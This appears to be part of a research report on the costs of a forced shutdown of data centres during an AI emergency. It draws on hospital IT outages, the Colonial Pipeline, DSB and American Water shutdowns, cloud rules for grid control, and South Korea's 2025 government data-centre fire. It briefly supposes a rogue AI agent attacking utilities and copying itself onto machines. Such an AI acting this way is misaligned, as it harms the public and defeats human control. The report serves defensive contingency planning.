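| Ambulance arrivals | The hospital may turn ambulances away | Neighbouring hospitals | Neighbours that are full, or have failed too |

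Emergency treatment usually continues during an outage, but more slowly and with less information. One clinician on Reddit described a four-hour delay for troponin, the blood test used to diagnose heart attacks. Intensive care is especially vulnerable because its staff often rely on computers to calculate doses.

Hospitals may also not realise they depend on a system until it fails. At the hospital in Dax, France, a cyberattack disabled the system that tracked sterilised instruments. Staff could no longer confirm that equipment was sterile, so they cancelled operations. A hospital listing the systems its surgeons need might well leave that one out.

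### How long paper lasts

A hospital's buffer, the time it can continue without the lost service, depends on how much work it is trying to do. The easiest case is an outage that the hospital schedules itself. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that switched its information system off from 2:00 to 3:30 am, after warning every department. Staff looked up records in a backup program and issued 22 prescriptions through an emergency system, each of which took an average of 19 minutes to carry out. The fallback worked, but it had to handle only about one prescription every four minutes.

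The workload is much heavier during the day. Paul Biddinger, the chief preparedness officer at Mass General Brigham, said in Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* that laboratory staff phone each result to a doctor when systems are down, and that they cannot keep up with thousands of tests a day. The group now relies on runners to carry written results. It has also added boxes to its paper forms that prompt doctors for the drug, dose, concentration and time.

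Records also become less accurate when systems are down. In a children's emergency department, faults in the recorded data rose from 4.7% to 19.7% during the 2021 cyberattack on Ireland's health service, then fell to 5.1% once systems returned (Leonard, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2023, *Learnings From a National Cyberattack Digital Disaster During the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*).

Dennis and colleagues cite an average downtime of more than 24 days after a successful attack on a hospital. Hospitals cope partly by doing less. One cancer centre in Straw and colleagues' review initially saw 41% fewer outpatients after an attack and 63% fewer visits for infusions such as chemotherapy. A hospital working on paper can probably maintain near-normal service through a quiet night or get through a working day if it cancels planned treatment. Beyond that, it increasingly depends on other hospitals to take its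 patients.

### Spillover to other hospitals

In May 2021, ransomware disabled four hospitals in San Diego County for about four weeks. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two nearby emergency departments whose computers were still working. They compared the four weeks before the attack with the four weeks during it and the four weeks after, covering 19,857 visits.

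| Measure at the two unaffected departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits a day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals in four weeks | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment room (minutes) | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Median stay for patients then admitted (minutes) | 614 | 822 | 680 |
| Suspected-stroke alerts | 59 | 103 | 65 |

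Some of this increase may have had other causes. The study has no comparison region, and daily visits were still well above their starting level after the attack, which could mean that demand was rising anyway. But ambulance arrivals rose by 35% and then mostly fell back, as would be expected if ambulances had been diverted. Despite the increase, stroke patients did not wait longer for a brain scan or treatment.

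The four attacked hospitals handled about 25% of the county's inpatients. If all of those patients had spread evenly over the county's other hospitals, each would have received a third more, which fits the size of the rise. If half of a region's hospital capacity failed together, the remaining half would have to take twice its normal load, and few hospitals have that much room.

A cyberattack usually hits one hospital group, whereas the CrowdStrike update disrupted hundreds of hospitals on the same morning. Closing a cloud region could likewise affect several hospitals in a city if they bought software from the same supplier. Distance also limits how much other hospitals can help. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* (2024) found that the nearest hospital not under attack was four to seven times further away, in distance and travel time, for rural hospitals than for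 urban ones.

### Harm to patients

No study seems to have counted deaths from the CrowdStrike outage, so the evidence on mortality comes from ransomware attacks. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) uses records from Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to study 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It compares attacked hospitals with others in the same state but outside the local hospital market, and treats the timing of attacks as random because no hospital characteristic consistently predicted it. In-hospital deaths rose by 34% to 38% among patients already admitted when an attack began. Straw and colleagues put the total at 69 to 76 deaths over the six years.

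The 69 deaths are a statistical estimate of the difference between the actual number of deaths and the number expected from the comparison hospitals, so the individual patients cannot be identified. The percentage is relative to the usual death rate and does not mean that a third of inpatients died.

Researchers have counted some harms directly, but usually in small groups. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) reports on people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital and were taken to unaffected hospitals near the San Diego attack. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack and returned to 41% afterwards. There were only 24 such cardiac arrests that month, so 4.5% is about one person. The working-paper version of *Hacked to Pieces* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay), which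 uses far more data, found no rise in deaths among patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals. Both results could be right, because cardiac arrest is unusually sensitive to delay and makes up a small part of all admissions.

The length of an outage probably matters a great deal. The WannaCry attack of 2017 reached more than 80 hospitals in England's NHS but was stopped within a day. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6% fewer admissions at infected hospitals, but no detectable difference in deaths. A forced stop lasting a few hours may therefore do little measurable harm to patients, while one lasting weeks could plausibly kill some. The mortality studies cannot show at what point between hours and weeks a stop becomes dangerous.

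### Records in the cloud and clinical AI

There is little evidence on what happens to a hospital when the cloud service behind its records becomes unavailable. In the closest cases, which involve cancer treatment, the hospital's own computers could be working properly and still be of no use. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* describes attacks on a radiotherapy supplier whose cloud storage served more than 40 health systems. One of them, Yale New Haven Health, had to stop treating more than 200 cancer patients for over a week and sent patients to nearby hospitals. Straw and colleagues found reports of clinicians reconstructing chemotherapy doses from memory after losing cloud platforms.

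Mass General Brigham has a computer in each clinical area that periodically copies essential records and standard sets of medical instructions to its own disk, for use when the network fails. These computers should help if a cloud region shuts down, provided that staff can sign in without the cloud. They would have been less reliable in July 2024 if they ran Windows and Falcon like the computers around them.

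There is even less evidence on the sudden loss of clinical AI. Hospitals use AI models to draft notes from recorded consultations and to flag urgent findings on scans, but the outage studies cover only records, scanners and desktops. In principle, doctors can write the notes themselves and radiologists can read scans without the flags. They may not be able to do this at their usual speed, especially if their department has scheduled more patients because the AI saved time.

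The decline of paper shows that staff can lose familiarity with a fallback, even one that was once the ordinary way of working. Biddinger guesses that perhaps half of Mass General Brigham's staff had never really worked on paper. Operating-theatre nurses interviewed in Sweden for *When is digital documentation at its best* were unsure how they would document care if their systems stopped. *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes a simulated ransomware attack at a German university hospital that was, as far as its organisers knew, the first exercise of its kind at a large German hospital. According to Cascella in *Withstanding a Digital Darkness Event*, the American patient-safety organisation ECRI named unpreparedness for a sudden loss of systems among its top ten health technology hazards for 2026.

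Practice can restore some of the skill. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, run what Digital Health Insights calls "shadow outages", in which staff switch to manual procedures so the hospital can find the gaps. A hospital could similarly test its dependence on AI by turning a model off for one announced shift and measuring how far the work fell behind.

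## Deliberate IT shutdowns at a pipeline, a railway and a water company

An AI emergency shutdown would be deliberate, unlike the accident that cut off American hospitals' computers in July 2024. The closest precedents are shutdowns by companies that found intruders in their networks and switched systems off before the damage could spread. In May 2021 one such shutdown halted the pipeline that supplies nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In October 2022 another halted the trains of Denmark's largest railway operator. In October 2024 the largest regulated water company in the United States also switched systems off, but its customers still had water.

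Pipeline, railway and water companies run information technology (IT) systems, which handle email, billing and staff rotas, and operational technology (OT) systems, which control pumps, valves and signals. They try to keep the two on separate networks so that someone who hacks the billing system cannot open a valve.

### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Colonial Pipeline normally carries more than 100 million gallons of petrol, diesel and jet fuel a day from refineries on the Gulf Coast as far as New York Harbor. Just before 5:00 am on Friday 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on an office system and told the control room supervisor, who ordered the whole line shut down. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 am, roughly an hour after the note was found, and by 6:10 am they had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipe, according to the company's then chief executive, Blount (2021), in *Testimony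 of Joseph Blount*. The supervisor did not need Blount's permission, because anyone at Colonial may stop work they believe is unsafe.

The criminals had encrypted office systems. Nobody at Colonial yet knew how they had got in or how far they had gone, and the supervisor wanted to keep them out of the control network. Colonial stopped the fuel because it could not quickly establish that its controls were safe. *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, records Blount telling senators that stopping the pipeline was worth it if there was a "one percent chance" that the control system was compromised. A month after the attack, investigators from the security firm Mandiant had still found no evidence that the criminals had reached that system.

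The restart took about five and a half days. While technicians scanned the systems for malware, other staff drove more than 29,000 miles along the route, partly to check that nobody had attacked the pipe itself. They read pressure gauges by hand because staff could not see them from the control room. They also kept the fuel in the pipe under pressure, which made the restart much quicker. On the second day, Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million for a decryption tool, which worked imperfectly. It began to return all its lines to service on the evening of Wednesday 12 May, but seven finance systems did not come back until the week of Blount's testimony in June.

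Within hours of the attack, Colonial was running some local lines by hand. Its operations team discussed running the whole system that way but concluded that repairing the office systems needed for a restart would be quicker. Blount said that many of the people who used to run pipelines manually had retired or were about to, and that Colonial was fortunate to have a few left.

Drivers panic-bought fuel. Senator Josh Hawley said nearly 16,000 petrol stations ran dry, and Blount described people filling rubbish bags with petrol. It is unclear how much of the shortage came from missed deliveries and how much from hoarding, but hoarding uses up a buffer faster just when dependants need it most. The federal government eased the supply problem by letting lorry drivers work longer hours and carry heavier loads. It also let Colonial report to every agency through a daily call with the Department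 of Energy, which Blount recommended for future emergencies.

Colonial had some warning about its ability to restart. The federal pipeline regulator inspected its control-room procedures in 2020, the year before the attack, and soon afterwards told the company about probable violations. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company* reports that one was a failure to prepare adequately for shutting down and restarting the line manually. The regulator later proposed penalties totalling $986,400 for all the alleged violations. The law firm Vinson & Elkins objected in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* that such a penalty could discourage pipeline companies from shutting down when attackers threaten to take control. The worry is reasonable, but the alleged failure was in preparing for a shutdown,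 and Colonial could have prepared better without being any slower to stop. A regulator could promise not to punish precautionary shutdowns and still fine companies that never practise restarting.

### Supeo and the Danish trains, October 2022

On the morning of Saturday 29 October 2022, the Danish railway operator DSB stopped all its trains because Supeo, a small software supplier, had shut down its servers. Supeo did so after finding that criminals had broken into its testing environment, where developers try out software before releasing it, Euronews (2022) reports, citing DSB's head of security. He said that the criminals were after money and had not targeted DSB or the railway infrastructure.

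One of the programs that relied on Supeo's servers was an app that gave train drivers their speed limits and details of work on the track, according to Kovacs, in *Cyberattack Causes Trains to Stop in Denmark*. Without it, drivers had to stop, even though the signals, track and trains still worked. Local trains resumed at 1 pm, but long-distance services did not recover until the next day, according to the International Railway Journal's *Rail's digital vulnerabilities worry cyber experts* (2023). Part of that extra delay was presumably the time needed to return trains and crews to their scheduled positions.

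DSB had almost no buffer. If each driver's tablet had stored that day's speed limits and track works, the trains might have kept running until the information went out of date. Josef Doppelbauer, the head of the EU's railway agency, cited the case to show how an attack on a small supplier can affect a whole network.

Italy's state railway had a better outcome in March 2022, when ransomware hit its office systems. As a precaution, its passenger company, Trenitalia, shut down many IT services, including ticket sales at stations. Passengers could still buy tickets online, or pay on board without a penalty if they had been unable to buy one. Some staff tablets were also affected, but Trenitalia had mainly switched off services that trains can run without.

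### American Water, October 2024

American Water discovered unauthorised activity in its networks on 3 October 2024. To protect customers' data and prevent further harm, it disconnected or deactivated some systems, took its customer portal offline and stopped sending bills, according to its *IT Security FAQs*. The company told investors about the intrusion the following Monday, according to TechTarget's *American Water discloses breach, utilities unaffected*.

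By 10 October the portal was working again, billing was resuming, and the company was reconnecting its other systems step by step. American Water (2024) promised not to charge late fees for the period and said it had no indication of any effect on its water and wastewater plants or on water quality. CPO Magazine reports that the call centre was working again and that some customers had to rebook appointments. The evidence that the plants were unaffected comes from the company itself, but a serious interruption to the water supply would have been hard to hide.

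### Why only the water company kept its service running

| | Colonial Pipeline | Supeo and DSB | American Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The control-room supervisor | The supplier | The company |
| What they switched off | The pipeline and its control network | The supplier's servers | The customer portal, billing and some other systems |
| What stopped as a side effect | Fuel deliveries to 13 states and Washington, DC | Every DSB train | Some customer appointments |
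| Time until service returned | About five and a half days | Hours for local trains; until the next day for long-distance trains | A week for the portal; no reported interruption to water |
| Had intruders reached the control systems? | Apparently not | No | Apparently not |
| Could staff run the service without the missing systems? | Only on some local lines | No | Yes |

The intruders seem to have stayed out of the control systems in all three cases, so the separation of control systems from office systems cannot by itself explain the different outcomes. The outcomes depended on whether staff could work without the systems that were off. American Water's staff could treat and pump water while billing was down. DSB's drivers could not drive safely without the speed limits supplied by an app, even though the app did not control the trains. Colonial needed several office systems to restart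 its pipeline, so its control network depended on them despite being separate.

The operator also needs to be able to check quickly that the networks are separate. If Colonial's supervisor could have confirmed at 5 am that nothing could pass from the office network to the pumps, there might have been no reason to shut down the pipeline. SAMSIK's *Cybertruslen mod transportsektoren* (2025), a threat assessment by Denmark's civil-protection agency, finds that in the great majority of stoppages linked to ransomware, the victims halted operations themselves to keep the attack from spreading. It describes an exception in 2023 at Nagoya, Japan's largest port, where ransomware locked the computers running the container-handling system and five terminals could not operate for two days.

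An AI emergency could cause many precautionary stops at once. The rogue agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario had utilities among its few hundred victims. Once the news was out, every utility would have to decide, as Colonial did, whether to stop as a precaution, even if the agent had never touched its network. Suppose 200 utilities each correctly estimated a 1% chance that the agent was in their control systems, and all of them stopped. About 198 of those stops would protect nothing, and together they would probably do more harm than closing the data centre. Officials could prevent some of these stops by quickly telling utilities which networks the agent had reached and how to look for it.

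Switching off a data centre would affect the organisations that depend on it as Supeo's decision affected DSB. The people who switched it off would not run the dependent services and might not know what they were. Supeo presumably knew that train drivers used its app, but a cloud provider would often know less, because many dependants, like the hospitals that use System C, are its customers' customers.

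### Cloud use in electricity control rooms

A forced shutdown of a cloud region would affect the electricity supply more if grid operators ran their control systems there. Large operators in North America mostly do not, because of rules that predate the modern cloud. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the bulk power system, meaning the large power stations and high-voltage lines. Its cybersecurity rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, date from 2006 and rest on the assumption that a utility owns and controls its own equipment, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026).

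Utilities must identify and protect each programmable device in their control systems. Folkerth (2026) explains in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* that device-based rules do not fit cloud services, because a customer rents a service and cannot point to the machine that provides it. He is on the team revising the standards but was giving his own views. The rules also rely heavily on guarding the edge of a network, while cloud security relies more on checking the identity of whoever tries to connect.

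The team that drafted most of the standards' current terms between 2010 and 2012 never considered that a control system might be located off the utility's own site, according to Tom Alrich, a commentator on the standards, in Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*. He finds that most utilities use the cloud far more for office work than for control. In *Waist deep in the Big Muddy*, Alrich writes that larger utilities and power producers would risk breaching many of the requirements if they monitored or operated the grid from the cloud.

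The restriction is looser for small operators. NERC's standards divide control systems into low, medium and high impact, and a control centre for power stations moves from low to medium when it reaches 1,500 megawatts. Low-impact centres are already allowed to use the cloud. Folkerth reports that some smaller companies do, and that they are growing past the threshold. Alrich, in Energy Central's *What cloud risks does CIP need to address*, says he knows of only a few cases. Neither gives a count, so it is unclear how many megawatts operators control through the cloud.

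Large control rooms may still depend on the cloud indirectly. Folkerth lists work management, network monitoring, security software and the second step of signing in among the tools that suppliers are moving to it. If the cloud region hosting the sign-in service shut down, operators already logged in could probably carry on, but an engineer trying to log in to fix a fault might be locked out. Utilities may also store information about their control systems in the cloud, subject to two standards that Mejia describes in *Grid Transformation*. That could include the diagrams and settings that engineers would need in an emergency.

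NERC is rewriting its standards to cover cloud systems. A New England grid operator, a council of grid operators and EDF Renewables, a power producer, asked for the change in July 2023, according to NERC's *Cyber Security* (2024). The drafting team first tried to fit the cloud into the existing standards, but by August 2025 it had found that this would require too many changes. It chose to write a parallel "100-series", which sets security objectives and lets each utility decide how to meet them. Utilities could keep the old rules for systems with no cloud component but would have to use the new ones for any system that has one.

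Industry comments on the plan were mostly positive. The team published draft text for four of the standards in summer 2026, and a formal ballot was due later that year, according to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series*. Morgan Lewis says the target for completing the project is the end of 2027, with review by the federal regulator to follow. Large North American control rooms will therefore probably stay on utilities' own premises until at least 2028, so a forced stop of a cloud region before then should leave them running.

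The evidence on railways is thinner. Denmark's transport ministry lists cloud services among the digital systems that increasingly support signalling and traffic monitoring, but this doesn't mean that any signals run from the cloud. SAMSIK describes a synchronisation fault in the Danish digital signalling system that delayed and cancelled trains across much of Jutland in November 2024. Nobody had attacked or switched off anything, which suggests that a railway can become dependent on a digital system even if it owns that system.

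### Solar inverters, batteries and small waterworks

NERC's rules leave out most of the small equipment at the edge of the grid. Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, which convert their direct current into alternating current. Manufacturers and energy companies can often monitor and adjust inverters through a cloud service. NERC's January 2026 roadmap, quoted by Folkerth, lists inverter control as one of the main areas in which cloud-based systems for grid operations are growing, along with data analysis, AI, security tools and local distribution networks, but the quoted passage gives no figures.

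A single cloud service could control as much power as a large control centre through devices that are each too small to attract regulation. For example, 300,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each add up to 1,500 megawatts, the threshold for a medium-impact control centre. If the service stopped, the batteries would probably keep their last settings, and the grid would be fine until the operator needed to change them. The danger is greater if the devices all respond to the lost connection in the same way, for instance by switching to standby. Officials would want to ask manufacturers how their devices behave when the connection fails, since few customers are likely to know.

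Water utilities also control equipment remotely, since a small waterworks may have nobody on site for much of the day. Operators can connect through the cloud, a private radio link or an ordinary internet connection. SAMSIK describes an attack in late 2024 in which pro-Russian activists manipulated the control system of a small Danish waterworks. Low pressure briefly left 450 households without water. Then the pressure rose too high and burst a pipe, leaving about 50 households without water for several hours. The agency thinks the attackers chose the waterworks because it was poorly protected.

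The attack shows what someone with remote access can do, but not what happens when a utility loses that access. If a cloud stop cut off a remotely controlled waterworks, its pumps would probably follow their last instructions, and the utility would have to send someone to run it. That might be easy for one site but difficult for forty on the same evening. One case in Denmark is not enough to estimate how many small waterworks elsewhere are controlled remotely, or how many depend on a cloud service. A national estimate would need a survey of utilities.

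### Cloud analytics and AI

The three shutdowns took place between 2021 and 2024, and the separation between office and control systems may be weakening as operators adopt cloud analytics and AI. Folkerth says security tools installed on a utility's own site are becoming less capable and more expensive than their cloud equivalents, which gives utilities a reason to move to the cloud. The request that started NERC's project also covers every type of control system in the standards. If the project succeeds, regulators will for the first time have a standard route for putting the control of large parts of the grid in the cloud.

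So far, there is better evidence of plans and pressure to move controls than of large operators actually moving them. Alrich's few known cases and the slow progress of the new standards suggest that the separation still holds at large North American utilities. It is probably weakest at small power producers, at remotely controlled waterworks and in home equipment, where the rules are lighter and fewer staff can step in.

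Utilities may be wrong to assume they can safely lose an analytics program because it only reads data and gives advice. The Danish train drivers' app only supplied information, but the drivers could not work without it. An AI forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand could become just as necessary if the utility stopped employing people who can make the forecast themselves, as happened with manual skills at Colonial. Losing the AI might barely affect a utility in the first year but force it to cut back its operations by the fifth.

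Moving to the cloud can also make a utility safer. NERC's roadmap cites greater redundancy and faster recovery from attacks as benefits of cloud services, and a small waterworks that now relies on one old computer could well be better off. It would have fewer small failures of its own but would be exposed to rare, large ones shared with many other customers, such as the forced shutdown of a cloud region.

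The new NERC standards are a chance to plan for the loss of cloud services. They are to include one specifically on the cloud, which had no draft in April 2026. Morgan Lewis expects it to cover who is responsible for what, and expects utilities to need contract terms on matters such as incident notice and help with response. The drafters could also require utilities to test regularly, and show, how long they can operate with their cloud services disconnected. They could require providers to state how much warning they would give before a forced stop, even if they would give none.

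## The South Korean government data centre fire of September 2025

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a battery fire broke out in Daejeon at the main data centre of the National Information Resources Service (NIRS), the agency that hosts computer systems for South Korea's ministries. By morning every system in the building was off, some because the fire had damaged them and the rest because staff had switched them off. Because of that deliberate shutdown, the fire is a closer precedent for a forced stop of a shared site than any outage that began with a software fault. The government also published a good deal about what stopped and when it came back.

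### Switching off the building

Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries, part of the site's backup power, from a fifth-floor server room to the basement. NIRS had ordered the move because a 2022 fire at another data centre had shown the danger of keeping such batteries near servers. The state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, found that the workers came from unregistered subcontractors and had disconnected only one of eight battery racks, according to 김 (2026), *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*.

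The official timeline is in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a reform plan from South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회). The fire started at about 8:15 pm. Staff cut the power to the burning room at 11:02 pm and shut down all the systems in the building between 2:50 and 6:20 am.

The fire manual required staff to cut the room's power themselves, but they had not done so when firefighters arrived, and they asked the firefighters not to use water, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). They were afraid of damaging the equipment. Colonial's supervisor took about an hour to begin stopping a pipeline in response to a ransom note, while staff in Daejeon took nearly three hours to cut the power to a room that was visibly on fire. The operator of an AI site might hesitate even longer if the danger were elsewhere and the only evidence were an official's word.

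Staff switched off the rest of the building because the fire had disabled the cooling. They feared that the servers would overheat, Vice Minister Kim Minjae said, according to Asia Business Daily's *Proactive Shutdown to Safeguard Information Systems*. The shutdown took three and a half hours, although nobody was resisting it. It is unclear how much of that time was spent deciding what to do, but officials should probably not expect an orderly stop of several hundred systems to take only minutes.

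### The services that stopped

The government first counted 647 affected systems. The fire had destroyed 96, and staff had shut down the other 551 (85%) as a precaution, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). On 9 October the government raised the total to 709, as Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* reports. It is unclear how many of the additional 62 were damaged. The correction came thirteen days after the fire, so the government did not have an accurate list of what ran in its own building, and an official ordering an AI shutdown might well have a less accurate one.

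Of the first 647 systems, 436 served the public and 211 were internal, according to The Korea Times (2025). Government24, the main portal for public services, and Korea Post's postal and banking systems went down just before the Chuseok holiday. People could not book cremations online. Officials lost their email and used private messaging apps until it returned, and companies could not use the state procurement system, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

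The disruption spread to private companies when identity checks failed. Many South Koreans carry a government ID on their phones, and *South Korea restores some services after data centre fire* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that the fire disrupted its use for internet banking. The banks' own computers were elsewhere and unharmed, so a list of the systems in the building would have missed the banks, just as AWS's customer list misses the hospitals that use System C.

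There is less evidence about the effects on emergency services. The safety ministry named the National Police Agency and the National Fire Agency among the affected organisations. The Daejeon centre also ran a system for the fire service's ambulances and another for managing donated organs, tissue and blood. Both presumably stopped with everything else, but it is unclear whether any emergency call went unanswered or any patient was harmed.

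Some offices had a manual fallback. The justice ministry told people who needed immigration certificates to collect them in person at a local immigration office, and waived the fee (법무부's *국가정보자원관리원 화재 관련 출입국 사실증명 발급 안내* (2025)). This works for a document people need occasionally and can wait a day for, but it would not work for a login that a bank checks thousands of times an hour.

### The order in which systems returned

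NIRS restarted the building in stages. Staff restored cooling on the lower floors at 5:30 am on 28 September and network and security equipment at 11:25 am, then began restoring government systems at 8 pm. The staged restart may have avoided the congestion that slowed AWS's recovery, but no systems were back a day after the fire.

South Korea graded government systems from 1 to 4, giving the top grade to those that were important and heavily used. The government said it would prioritize services that affected public safety, property and economic activity.

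| Date | Days since the fire | Systems restored | Share | Grade 1 systems restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 3 | 62 of 647 | 10% | 16 of 36 |
| 7 October | 11 | 163 of 647 | 25% | Unknown |
| 15 October | 19 | 309 of 709 | 44% | 31 of 40 |
| 24 October | 28 | 481 of 709 | 68% | 34 of 40 |
| 31 October | 35 | 631 of 709 | 89% | 40 of 40 |
| 14 November | 49 | 693 of 709 | 98% | 40 of 40 |
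| 30 December | 95 | 709 of 709 | 100% | 40 of 40 |

The early counts come from Asia Business Daily's *96 Systems Completely Destroyed, Four Weeks Expected for Relocation and Setup* and a later report in the same paper. The mid-October row is from its *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire*, and the end-of-October row is from another of its updates. The last two rows are from the strategy committee. One week after the fire, the share of systems restored was between 15%, the figure for 1 October in 비즈한국's *Fire at the National Information Resources Service*, and 25%, the figure for 7 October.

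Grade 1 systems came back sooner on average, but the grades influenced the order of restoration less than the government's statements implied. Asia Business Daily's *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%... 'Munseo24' Service Resumes* reports that, as of 24 October, 34 of 40 systems were restored in Grade 1, 52 of 68 in Grade 2, 183 of 261 in Grade 3 and 212 of 340 in Grade 4. If staff had worked strictly by grade, the same 481 restorations would have covered every system in the top three grades and 112 in Grade 4. Instead, 212 systems in Grade 4, the least important grade, were running while 22 in Grades 1 and 2 were still down.

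The auditors blame poor planning for the slow recovery. NIRS's 2025 manual set no target recovery times by system grade, so staff concentrated first on the worst-damaged rooms. Of the 58 systems that the auditors considered most urgent, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, and 10 of those took more than four, according to Financial News.

Physical damage must also explain some of the delay. Room 8 on the fifth floor had no power until 11 October, after staff had cleaned out the dust, and they did not finish cleaning the storage units in room 7 until 17 October. A system could not run in a room without electricity, whatever its grade. The only quick remedy would have been to run it somewhere else, but moving systems proved slow. The government planned to rebuild all 96 destroyed systems at its centre in Daegu within four weeks, but it eventually moved only 16 there and finished on 30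 December.

Some of the grades were also wrong. The fire agency's rescue information system was only Grade 3 and returned on 16 October (Asia Business Daily, *Restoration Rate of National Information Resources Systems Reaches 45.6%*). National Secretary, which reminds people of things like expiring passports, was Grade 1 (Asia Business Daily, *79.5% of National Information Systems Restored*, 2025). People may hardly miss a popular service for a month, while a rescue system matters a great deal to its few users. The interior ministry has since acknowledged that it graded some systems affecting life, safety and property too low (한, *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다*, 2026).

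### Lost data and missing standby systems

The Daejeon centre had too few backups, which are copies of data, and too few standby systems, which can also run the service if the original fails. A standby system needs servers, software and network connections at another site.

The largest loss was G-Drive, where officials stored their work files. *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* (Jennings-Trace, 2025) reports that the fire destroyed more than 850 terabytes that had no backup. Auditors found that NIRS had excluded G-Drive and a collection of fire agency data from its backups because they were large and unstructured.

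김 reports that another 237 systems kept their originals and backups in the same server room, and that the fire destroyed both. If the government was right that only 96 systems were directly damaged, the fire can't have destroyed most of these 237. The rest were presumably in rooms that the fire didn't damage.

Only 54 of the 709 systems had any standby arrangement, and NIRS used seven of these in the recovery. An official at one agency told the strategy committee that the agency had asked NIRS for a standby for a Grade 1 system in March 2024. NIRS refused a month later because it had not yet settled its policy on standbys for that grade. Other agencies built whatever standbys their budgets allowed, with no common standard. A NIRS official said that many systems lacked up-to-date copies elsewhere, so staff had to recover data by hand and wait for new equipment.

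NIRS's dedicated backup centre at Gongju could not take over either. The ministry's plan to copy Daejeon's most important data there in real time was still incomplete a year after the fire. The Financial News editorial *Backup Activation Delayed Due to Budget Shortage* (2025) blamed a lack of money for the delay in getting backups working. It is unclear why 47 of the 54 existing standbys went unused. Some may have held only copied data, which is of little use without servers to run it on.

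### How far the comparison holds

Recovery from an ordered shutdown should be quicker than in Daejeon, because the equipment would be intact and officials could give notice. But even undamaged systems in Daejeon were slow to return. Only 163 of the original 647 systems were running on 7 October, eleven days after the fire, so at least 388 of the 551 that staff had switched off as a precaution were still down. The building first needed cooling, cleaning and electrical repairs, and some intact systems may have relied on damaged equipment upstairs. After an ordered shutdown, the only one of these problems left would be dependencies between systems, since some cannot start until others have.

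Advance notice would help some dependants more than others. A hospital could print its patient list in ten minutes, but copying G-Drive's 850 terabytes over a dedicated 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about eight days, or about nineteen hours if the connection were ten times faster. Large data sets therefore need a second copy long before anyone orders a shutdown.

An AI shutdown could also last longer than the damage alone would suggest. NIRS wanted its systems back as soon as possible and could restart each one when it was ready. After an AI incident, investigators might want to check the machines for copies of the AI before any tenant's system restarted. Such hold points, which grid operators also use when they rebuild a dead network, add time. Customers whose only copy of their data was inside a sealed building could not reach it until the building was unsealed.

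### New grades, and few standbys so far

In April 2026 the interior ministry issued new rules, and it has since regraded about 15,000 public systems by how much a failure would affect people. According to 김 (2026), in *공공 정보시스템 1만5000여개 등급 전면 개편…정부24 등 73개 '국가핵심' 지정*, it put 73 in the top grade, including Government24, resident registration and the system behind the police emergency number, 112. The table combines the recovery targets that 한 reports with the strategy committee's proposals for standbys.

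| Grade | Example | Target time to restore | Data it may lose | Standby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Resident registration | Within 1 hour | None | Two sites running at the same time |
| A2 | Epidemic control | 3 to 12 hours | A few minutes' worth | A second system waiting at another site |
| A3 | Officials' document system | 1 to 5 days | A few minutes' worth | A live copy of the data, without a full set of servers |
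| A4 | Agency websites | Within 3 weeks | Whatever has changed since the last backup | A backup stored elsewhere |

Cost explains why the ministry does not give every system the best protection. The committee's plan for 2026 budgets 212 billion won for 13 systems that would run at two sites at once, about 16 billion won (roughly $12 million) each. Copying the data of another 121 systems costs 94 billion won, or about 0.8 billion each. The first group probably contains larger systems, so the price difference for similar systems may be less than twentyfold. Both programmes together cost less than the 351 billion won at which the auditors valued the fire's damage. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) notes that this figure includes social costs.

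The government has built little of this so far. Work on the 13 priority systems was due to start in October 2026 and finish by mid-2027. The other 121 should have their data copied to Gongju by then, but may not get servers there until 2028. According to *'국정자원 화재 잊었나'...경찰 25개 정보시스템 중 20개 재해복구 미구축* (김, 2026), 20 of the police's 25 important systems had no separate standby in October 2026, and some were due to get one only when the budget became available.

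One member of the committee's task force criticised the targets, saying that 12 hours and five days were too generous for cloud systems, and unachievable for older systems if an agency first had to buy servers through government procurement.

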